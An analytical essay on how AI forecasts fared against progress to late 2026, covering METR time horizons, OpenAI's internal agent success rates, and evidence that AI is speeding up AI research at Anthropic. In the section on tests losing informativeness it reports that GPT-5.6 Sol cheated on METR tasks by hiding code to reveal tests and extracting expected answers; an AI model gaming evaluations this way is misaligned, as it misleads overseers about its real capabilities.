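In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI released what seems to be an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, though formal validation could take several years. There had been some warning in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, 2026). Erdős had offered $500 for solving the problem. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis,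 another Millennium problem, came in November.

Few people outside the survey did much better. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who got it right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

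Forecasters on the site Metaculus were closer than the researchers. Their median answer to *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. The user isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem to fall, and the site's forecasters put the chance at 38%. The 2024 question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. People supplied the initial strategies for the Riemann proof, so it might not count on a strict reading. Forecasters who had the strict wording in mind were less wrong than their dates suggest.

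This one answer is also not a fair basis for judging the whole survey, because AI Impacts asks about dozens of milestones, and any list that long will contain a few terrible forecasts. Mathematics suits current training methods unusually well, but the researchers knew that in 2024, and many of them worked on these methods.

### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known predictions from company leaders have mostly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks the loudest public claims about AI, had settled five of its eleven by September 2026. It counted one as a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were all too early:

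- AI would make radiologists obsolete (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks).
- AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic).
- Agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman of OpenAI).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).

The site's method explains much of the difference between the one-in-five success rate it reports and Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. It marks each forecast as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that is three months late counts the same as one that is decades late. Altman's prediction about agents was probably months late, since coding agents became useful in December 2025. Radiologists are still working ten years after Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. The site also chooses the most prominent claims, which are likely to be bolder than a typical forecast.

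Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. The range is wide, but applying the rule would have been more useful than ignoring the leaders' forecasts, as many people did.

AI 2027, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the most detailed of the forecasts that predicted faster progress than has occurred. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then develops into superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans, during 2027. The forecasters considered this the single most likely path, but their median dates were later because they thought a long delay was more likely than an equally large speed-up.

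In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with each numerical prediction in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, their preliminary figure as of July 2026 was 75%. A further comparison in August, by Lifland and colleagues, gave 70 to 90%.

Those totals cover very different results. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress on the test, expecting 88% by the end of the year, when the best score was 81%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than AI 2027 predicted, but its annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.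 By September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, according to Todd, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest AI company.

Uplift was also behind the scenario's schedule, mainly because its authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. They had started the curve too high, which is a different mistake from making it too steep.

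The overall grade also depends on some choices of method. If Lifland and Kokotajlo average over individual predictions instead of categories, they get a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for 2025, though they consider this a worse guide. For METR's 80% time horizon, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published chart, which contained an error. To their credit, they reported both paces and chose the less flattering overall grade, but it would still be useful for outsiders to grade the scenario themselves.

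At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not use these dates as their forecast because they expected growth in compute and research staff to slow. Their February 2026 model, which accounted for that slowdown, put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

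### Forecasters who moved their dates

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. The record was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised that to 24 in case the recent faster trend was real. She thought there was a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

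Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. Half the doublings she had forecast by year-end had happened in about a month. Even at the old trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, the time horizon would reach 24 hours by around September.

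She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the January record, to 66 hours. She put more weight on the tasks themselves. METR had 19 that it thought would take a person over eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. That would take just over three doublings in ten months, faster than METR's trend of one doubling every four months. Nobody can check either figure precisely, because the original tasks could not measure horizons that long and METR has since added new ones.

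The forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, when enthusiasm about AI also cooled more widely. 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind Wiblin's podcast, attributes the change of mood to disappointment with the results of reasoning training. Training models to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything, so people in the industry expected that training them to reason about mathematics and code would also improve them at messier work, but it mostly didn't.

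In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The group has forecast several milestones, and its dates are comparable only when they refer to the same one. For the automated coder, which would replace a company's software engineers, the medians were:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

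Not all of that movement came from measured progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but after seeing Opus 4.6 he decided one year would be enough. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total move that quarter.

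The group's November forecast for 2027 belongs in a different table because it concerns an AI that could replace a company's researchers as well as its engineers. Lifland and colleagues based that forecast on a METR estimate that the model they had been using had not led them to expect. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now infer. Their scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but in 2026 they underestimated how much AI was speeding up progress, the question they had studied most.

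Some forecasts came true on time. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026, the founders of several startups were telling Alexander that their systems were making large profits on prediction markets. These reports are weak evidence, since founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it, but the predicted date looks about right.

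### How far to correct the next forecast

The record doesn't support bringing every forecast forward by a standard amount. The survey answer on mathematics allowed about 15 times as long as AI needed, counting up to the Riemann proof, and Todd's forecast for FrontierMath allowed about four times as long as needed. AI 2027 was too early, and so were company leaders, whose predictions took up to three times as long as they said to come true. In early 2025, raising the survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified because forecasters had been too cautious about the MATH contest would have made it less accurate.

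Todd, Cotra and the AI Futures group have all revised their methods or dates since the misses described here, so a reader who applies a further correction may count the same evidence twice. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed for proper calibration.

The direction of the error is better supported. Between 2021 and 2026, broad panels and surveys usually underestimated how quickly language models would gain abilities, especially in work that a computer can check. If such a panel's members last forecast a date for that kind of ability before autumn 2026, it is reasonable to lean towards an earlier date. The same forecasters have so far been right about GDP and jobs, so there is no comparable reason to expect changes there earlier than they forecast.

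## What do capability tests and records of real work show?

Most of the forecasts that were too low were about test scores. Test scores help show where AI progress is heading only if they track the work people want AI to do, and until recently there was little data on real work to compare them with. METR's time horizon came closest to a measure of such work, because it expresses a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google released figures on how often agents finish the jobs that the companies' own researchers give them. These figures imply far shorter time horizons than the ones METR measures.

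### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task. It says it hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, so one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average.

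METR then runs the model six times on every task, and a program marks the results. Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t, and β is how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

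*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports from METR's results that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points fix β at about 0.8. The formula then implies that GPT-5 should succeed 90% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes and 20% of the time at tasks of a little over 12 hours. Extrapolating further, its 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

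The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon may mean 20 or 30 minutes of running. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, but success varies from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them separately.

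The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR's contractors start each task with little context, as a new hire would, and METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need. METR also treats each time as exact, though some tasks have only a few successful attempts and others have none. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

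The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Most errors in the human times lengthen or shorten all the horizons together, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. One bias that could change the slope remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than METR reports.

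### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold every year. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

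A change in the trend can come partly from the choice of tasks. For its January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured many of the same models again. The measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, while GPT-5's rose 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and notes that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The November update changed the tasks again, so the small difference between 3.6 months and the earlier figure of four months is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

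METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results to train models. It found no similar speedup on WeirdML, which gives models no outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI concludes that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

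AI models are also getting better at designing evaluations, even though METR concluded in the November update that no AI-designed evaluation was useful. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, according to Newsroom America, and had rated models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The higher rating is consistent with the November verdict if a design can be competent without being one that a METR researcher would want to use. Two verbal grades a year apart are too little to extrapolate from, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

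In a June evaluation by METR, Claude Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model had solved before. On an open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information.

### How a test stops informing

Measuring a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves nearly every task, there is little evidence of where that point lies. The January set had 31 tasks with lengths of eight hours or more for people, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

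This is why the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 13 months of progress at the current pace. Its upper end is far above the best result METR reported for any public model nine months later.

METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on evidence that Anthropic supplied. As tests become too easy to measure the best models, outsiders have to rely more on what the companies choose to show them.

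New tasks help for a while, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. If the longest tasks in a new set were four times as long as the best model's horizon, models' horizons would reach that length in about seven months at the present rate. Mathematics tests such as FrontierMath have the same problem.

Cheating makes the scores even harder to interpret. METR began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The measured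 horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true.

A year-long software project may really be many tasks of a few weeks each. Cotra points out that teams routinely split projects lasting a month or a year, although a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to split between several people. In the extreme case, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could carry out a project of any size, with some agents managing and others completing the pieces, and a longer horizon would add nothing. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months, but she thinks it may work for a surprising number of software projects. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long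 a large team would take instead.

### The jobs that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) examines how coding agents performed on real work that the company's researchers gave them. An AI classifier reviews the researchers' sessions with the agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The analysis excludes cases where the outcome was uncertain.

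OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, used an updated version of the method to estimate how often agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

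Both rates at least doubled in seven months. But in October agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the jobs that would take a person an afternoon.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run for problems, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Serving code probably leaves more ways to fail because it has to be fast and work inside a large existing system, while monitoring mostly requires noticing when something has gone wrong. A single horizon for "AI research" would average over such differences.

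Success without help is a strict standard. A researcher who corrects an agent once and gets half a day's work from it has still saved a lot of time. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting those successes would more than double the success rate for that period.

OpenAI's researchers behave as if agents are useful. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. In a hypothetical trade-off, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. These answers come from people whose employer sells the agents. OpenAI also doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and it says spending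 rose partly because researchers switched to more expensive ones. Even so, usage on this scale would be hard to explain if agents only created more work.

Epoch AI ran a similar test outside the large AI companies. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

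### Are the test horizons 33 times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam thinks records like OpenAI's undermine the most influential charts in AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons and compared these with the horizons implied by OpenAI's and Google's internal data. At an 80% success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which came from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

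Naam also compared the internal figures with his estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He argues that the gap is also growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict.

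OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's formula to the two rates for October, with each band represented by its geometric midpoint, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. That is close to Naam's 12. The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, so the choice of success rate makes a large difference:

| Implied horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
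|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the horizon at 80% hardly changed. Two data points a month are too few for a precise estimate, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. But the pattern is plausible. Agents got much better at long jobs they previously couldn't do, and their reliability on short ones may have improved much less. Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for work that nobody will check, but it also makes progress look slowest.

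Naam's addendum discusses several objections to his comparison, including that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. Converting an ECI score into a time horizon adds a step that could introduce errors, and for the larger ratios it probably did. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success is almost the same as the 27 hours that METR reported in November at 50% success. If the newest models' success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about five hours at 80%. METR's own results therefore give a horizon about 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is not far below Naam's ratio of 33. His ratio of 133 seems to come largely from the conversion.

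**Impossible tasks.** METR checks its tasks before using them, but researchers may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there, or to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be. If a fifth of delegated jobs were impossible, even a perfect agent could not succeed on more than 80% of them. But impossible jobs can't explain most of the gap. If a tenth of the jobs in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible, leaving them out would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26. Leaving out a fifth would raise it to 44. To close the 25-fold gap, the great majority of failures would have to be on impossible jobs.

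OpenAI's data covers only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. People tend to hand over what they expect an agent to manage, which makes the success rate higher than it would be for all their work. They may also write vague requests because correcting an agent takes little effort, which lowers the rate. The effect on the trend is easier to judge, because researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, so the success rate rises more slowly than ability does. OpenAI had already seen delegation shift towards longer and higher-level work by August, and it warns that the November figures don't isolate changes in capability. This does more to weaken Naam's claim that the gap is widening than his claim that a gap exists.

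METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR's task lengths reflect how long the work takes people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a job would take a person, without anyone timing the work. If those estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI would count the same job as shorter than METR would, which would explain some of the gap.

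**Anthropic may be ahead.** Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, and he criticises the company for not publishing any. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR's later study inside Anthropic might have settled the question, but METR could not publish most of its best evidence. Still, a 25-fold advantage would equal nearly 17 months of progress at METR's latest rate, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic has so large a lead. Its Fable 5.2 was one of the models that fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

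Naam's main point holds despite these objections. A test horizon of a day does not mean that people can give an agent a day's work and expect it back finished. On messy work inside the companies that know the models best, the horizon is roughly ten times shorter at 50% success, and the gap is larger at 80%. The gap could shrink a good deal if the human times were comparable, but it is unlikely to vanish, since agents also do much worse in METR's own tests when people judge the whole result.

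The claim that real progress is far slower than the charts suggest has weaker support. It rests mainly on the 80% figures from a few months in which the work itself was changing. If the gap at 50% success stays at about twelvefold (METR's 27 hours against OpenAI's 2.2), performance on real work trails performance on tests by about 18 months, assuming one doubling every five months. If the 80% horizon really is stuck, the problem is more serious, because someone would still have to check even 20-minute jobs while agents took on longer projects. Another year of figures from OpenAI, with the mix of tasks held fixed, would make it much easier to tell which is happening.

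### Trials with people

Researchers can measure how much faster people work with AI by randomly allowing or forbidding its use. Test scores and records of delegated jobs don't measure this. METR ran such an experiment with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The result, which critics of AI hype still cite, applies to the tools of that time, months before coding agents became widely useful. It remains a good example of how a tool can do well on tests and still slow down an expert, who has to write the instructions, wait and correct the output.

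METR has since tried other ways of measuring the effect. Its *February 2026 progress report* mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This is much cheaper than a trial, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without the agent, and the 2025 result suggests that estimate is easy to get wrong.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a small randomised pilot that compared two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

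That is a large gain from changing only the model, and because everyone did the same task, it can't come from people delegating different work. But combining it with the 2025 result wouldn't give a reliable total speed-up over working without AI, because the trials used different people and different work, and Opus 4.6 was already far more capable than the tools in the earlier trial. Participants in the pilot also had a single number to improve, the script's running time, so they could tell immediately whether a change had helped. Researchers spend much of their time deciding which number is worth improving, and the pilot didn't measure whether the newer model helps with that.

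## Is AI speeding up its own development?

A model that makes people 1.8 times as fast at one research task speeds up work on its developer's next model by less than that, because researchers also wait for training runs, share scarce chips and spend weeks on ideas that fail. The important question is how much AI speeds up progress overall.

Whether AI is speeding up its own development matters more for future progress than any other disputed question. If AI drives AI research, the pace depends on how good the models already are, and extrapolating from past results may greatly underestimate progress within a year or two. If it doesn't, progress depends on money, chips and people, whose growth is easier to predict.

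### The feedback loop

Better AI helps researchers get more done, and their discoveries make AI better still. Two things limit this feedback loop. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further gain takes more work. They also have to test their ideas in experiments, and working faster doesn't give them more chips to run those experiments on.

A simple model from economics includes both:

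g = L^a · C^(1−a) / A^b

Here A is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute, and g is its growth rate. L is research labour, in which someone working twice as fast counts double, and C is the compute available for experiments. The equation combines L and C in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, where the exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute. The parameter b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

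Suppose AI multiplies researchers' speed by A^u, so that each doubling of software efficiency, A, makes them 2^u times as fast. If the number of researchers and the compute for experiments stay fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(au − b). When au is greater than b, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is hyperbolic. Growth is exponential if au equals b, and the growth rate falls toward zero if au is less than b.

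For example, if labour and compute matter equally (a = 0.5) and b is 1, growth speeds up only when each doubling of software efficiency makes researchers more than four times as fast. If b is 0.5 instead, they need to become only more than twice as fast. Public evidence on b and u isn't precise enough to show whether AI research meets this condition.

In practice companies keep hiring and buying chips, so progress doesn't die away below the threshold. It settles at a steady rate at least b / (b − au) times the old one. A feedback loop half as strong as an explosion requires is therefore enough to double the pace permanently.

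The model also shows how a one-time gain can pass for something bigger. Suppose software efficiency used to double every year, and AI then makes researchers ten times as fast and never improves on that. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the pace jumps and then falls back as ideas get harder:

| Time since the one-time gain | Software progress compared with the old pace |
|---|---|
| Start | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times |
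| 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times |

Software would improve about twice as fast as before, on average, over the first year. It would end up about 20 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and would be improving at its old rate.

The Cobb–Douglas form favours the loop in one respect, because it assumes that extra labour can make up for missing compute without limit. If some experiments need a fixed amount of compute however clever the researcher is, faster researchers will eventually spend more of their time waiting for compute.

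### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators, who spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

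The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of question difficulty, gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

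Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first would inflate the larger estimate, because a starting point that is too low makes later growth look too fast. Another possibility is that Anthropic progressed slowly before late 2025.

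The evidence for a speedup depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that, from public models alone, one can argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was the same before and after it. That is much harder to argue once the internal models released to staff since then are included, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated such models by when most employees could use them, which puts them on the same timeline as public ones.

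METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which weakens one rival explanation for the speedup. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview jump, had suggested that Anthropic might have trained an unusually large model and that the company's progress would slow once compute returned to trend. Hiring is harder to rule out, since one Anthropic researcher told METR it was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more.

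METR judged that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. METR also concluded that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". If METR is right, the speed-up so far comes mainly from people using AI.

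### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's judgment that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast rests on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These correspond roughly to the growth of A and the things that determine a and b in the model above, which are needed to judge whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

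*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take this finding on trust too, although it could be the most important one in the assessment.

There are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions, and not everyone on its team agreed with the estimate that the pace had doubled.

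In an earlier case, a redaction hid how close Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from AI was to a doubling. The company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. The public statement was accurate, but someone who read only that would have expected a noticeably smaller effect. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

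Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of the overall pace would be a much bigger event than it sounds. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted material. She takes the doubling as given and infers how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce it, which requires four assumptions.

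**AI can speed up its own development only through software.** Capability grows through larger training runs as well as better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double its pace for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that it would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if software supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

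**Labour and experiment compute matter equally.** With a = 0.5, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra uses the equal weighting for simplicity. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, gives labour a weight of 0.55, which would lower the range to 3.5 to 7.4 times.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping the pace doubled takes more uplift than doubling it did at the start. Human labour grows no faster than before, so AI must make up the difference.

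**The acceleration has already lasted several months.** Cotra therefore raises the range to about tenfold today, but warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

A tenfold uplift is as useful as letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is worth more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly describes a fourfold uplift as one that would leave a company indifferent between having its AI and having staff who fit four hours of work into every hour without any AI.

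The answer is very sensitive to the starting figure. The table repeats Cotra's first two steps, with software supplying between half and two-thirds of past progress, for smaller speed-ups that METR's evidence also allows:

| Overall pace due to AI | Basis | Software pace needed | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | Cotra's assumption | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
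| 1.7 times | METR's 1.9, with 80% of the increase due to AI | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| 1.3 times | METR's 1.4 for all developers, with 80% of the increase due to AI | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |

Cotra's adjustment for harder ideas is the least exact step, and under the simple model it could be far larger. If b is 1 and software efficiency used to double every year, the uplift must quadruple every year to keep software at twice its old pace, and rise 16-fold every year to keep it at three times that pace. After six months, a range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 36, with Cotra's tenfold near the bottom. Growth that fast is hard to believe, so perhaps ideas get harder more slowly than this, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

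### Do other measures show so large an uplift?

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report something similar. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence, since developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results were of little use for judging the overall risk.

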